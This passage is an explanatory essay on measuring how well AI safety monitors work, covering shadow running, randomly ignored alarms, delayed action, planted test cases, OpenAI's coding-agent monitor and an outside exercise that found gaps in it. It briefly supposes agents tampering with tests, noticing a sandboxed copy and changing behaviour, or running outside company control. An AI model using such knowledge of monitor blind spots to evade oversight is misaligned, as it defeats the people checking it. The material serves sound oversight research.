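Shadow running shows a developer what happens when actions the monitor would have blocked go ahead, which an audit of text can't show. The monitor records its scores but nobody acts on them, so the developer can compare alarms with outcomes at every score. The developer can also set the threshold on the service's own traffic, because a false-positive rate measured on one set of traffic is a poor guide to the rate on another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another.

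Shadow running shows how people and models behave when alarms have no consequences, but not how they respond once alarms block them. A developer can measure that response by acting on alarms for a random half of users and only recording them for the rest. In performative prediction terms, this samples the distribution map at two points. The comparison is valid only if users in one half don't pass on what they learn to users in the other.

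Developers can limit the risk by having the service ignore only a few borderline alarms. Suppose 1,000 alarms score just above the threshold, and the service ignores a random 100 of them. If eight of those lead to harm, then about 80 of the 1,000 would have led to harm if the service had ignored them all, with a 95% range of roughly 35 to 150. This estimate doesn't apply to alarms with much higher scores, which the service always acts on.

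With delayed action, the service lets a flagged case continue but stops it before it does any damage. For example, a bank's agent could prepare a suspicious transfer while the bank holds the payment for a day. A coding agent could carry on in a copy of the system with no access to real data. The developer then sees whether the agent would have completed the suspicious action, unless the agent notices the switch and changes its behaviour.

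Whether a flagged case may go through depends on how bad the worst outcome is and whether anyone can reverse it. If an agent may have tampered with a test, the developer can let the agent finish and discard the code. But a hospital should not withhold antibiotics from patients with a high predicted risk of septic shock to test the prediction, and an AI service should not release instructions for a biological weapon to test its monitor. In such cases, a developer can still run a new monitor in shadow, where its alarms have no effect, while an existing monitor continues to block. Reviewers can label the blocked text and compare the two monitors on it.

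Planted cases avoid the risk. The developer inserts known bad examples into the stream and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 of 100, its recall on that kind of case is probably between 82% and 95%. In the earlier example, reviewers would have to read all 99,000 unflagged conversations to find the same number of bad cases. Planted cases can also test the rest of the process, including whether an alarm reaches a person and whether that person reacts.

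Planted cases contain only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody has thought of, and they may also be too easy to catch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that five monitors were 1.1 to 3.2 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. A test built from refused requests would therefore overstate how many dangerous answers a monitor catches. Once feedback has changed the model, planted cases should also include its recent outputs.

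### What developers have checked in live monitoring

According to company figures reported by IT Brief UK, the monitor that watches OpenAI's internal coding agents covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. OpenAI also checked for misses and found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed.

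Employee reports are useful because they don't depend on the monitor, but they are not a random sample of bad behaviour. Suppose half of the bad cases are obvious and half are subtle. If the monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, its recall is 60%. But if employees notice only the obvious cases, the monitor will have flagged everything they report, and recall estimated from those reports will be 100%.

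At this scale, a random audit could easily miss every bad run. If the monitor had missed 1,000 bad runs among 20 million, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them 61% of the time. More practical checks would be planting test cases, auditing suspicious runs more heavily, and having outsiders try to get past the monitor. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers with access to OpenAI's code found several new vulnerabilities in this monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the patches.

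monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors. One claim is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents, and another is that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Both affect how many cases go undetected. A monitor that catches 86% of the bad behaviour it sees, but sees only 80% of it, catches 69% overall. An audit that samples only the monitored runs would still report 86%.
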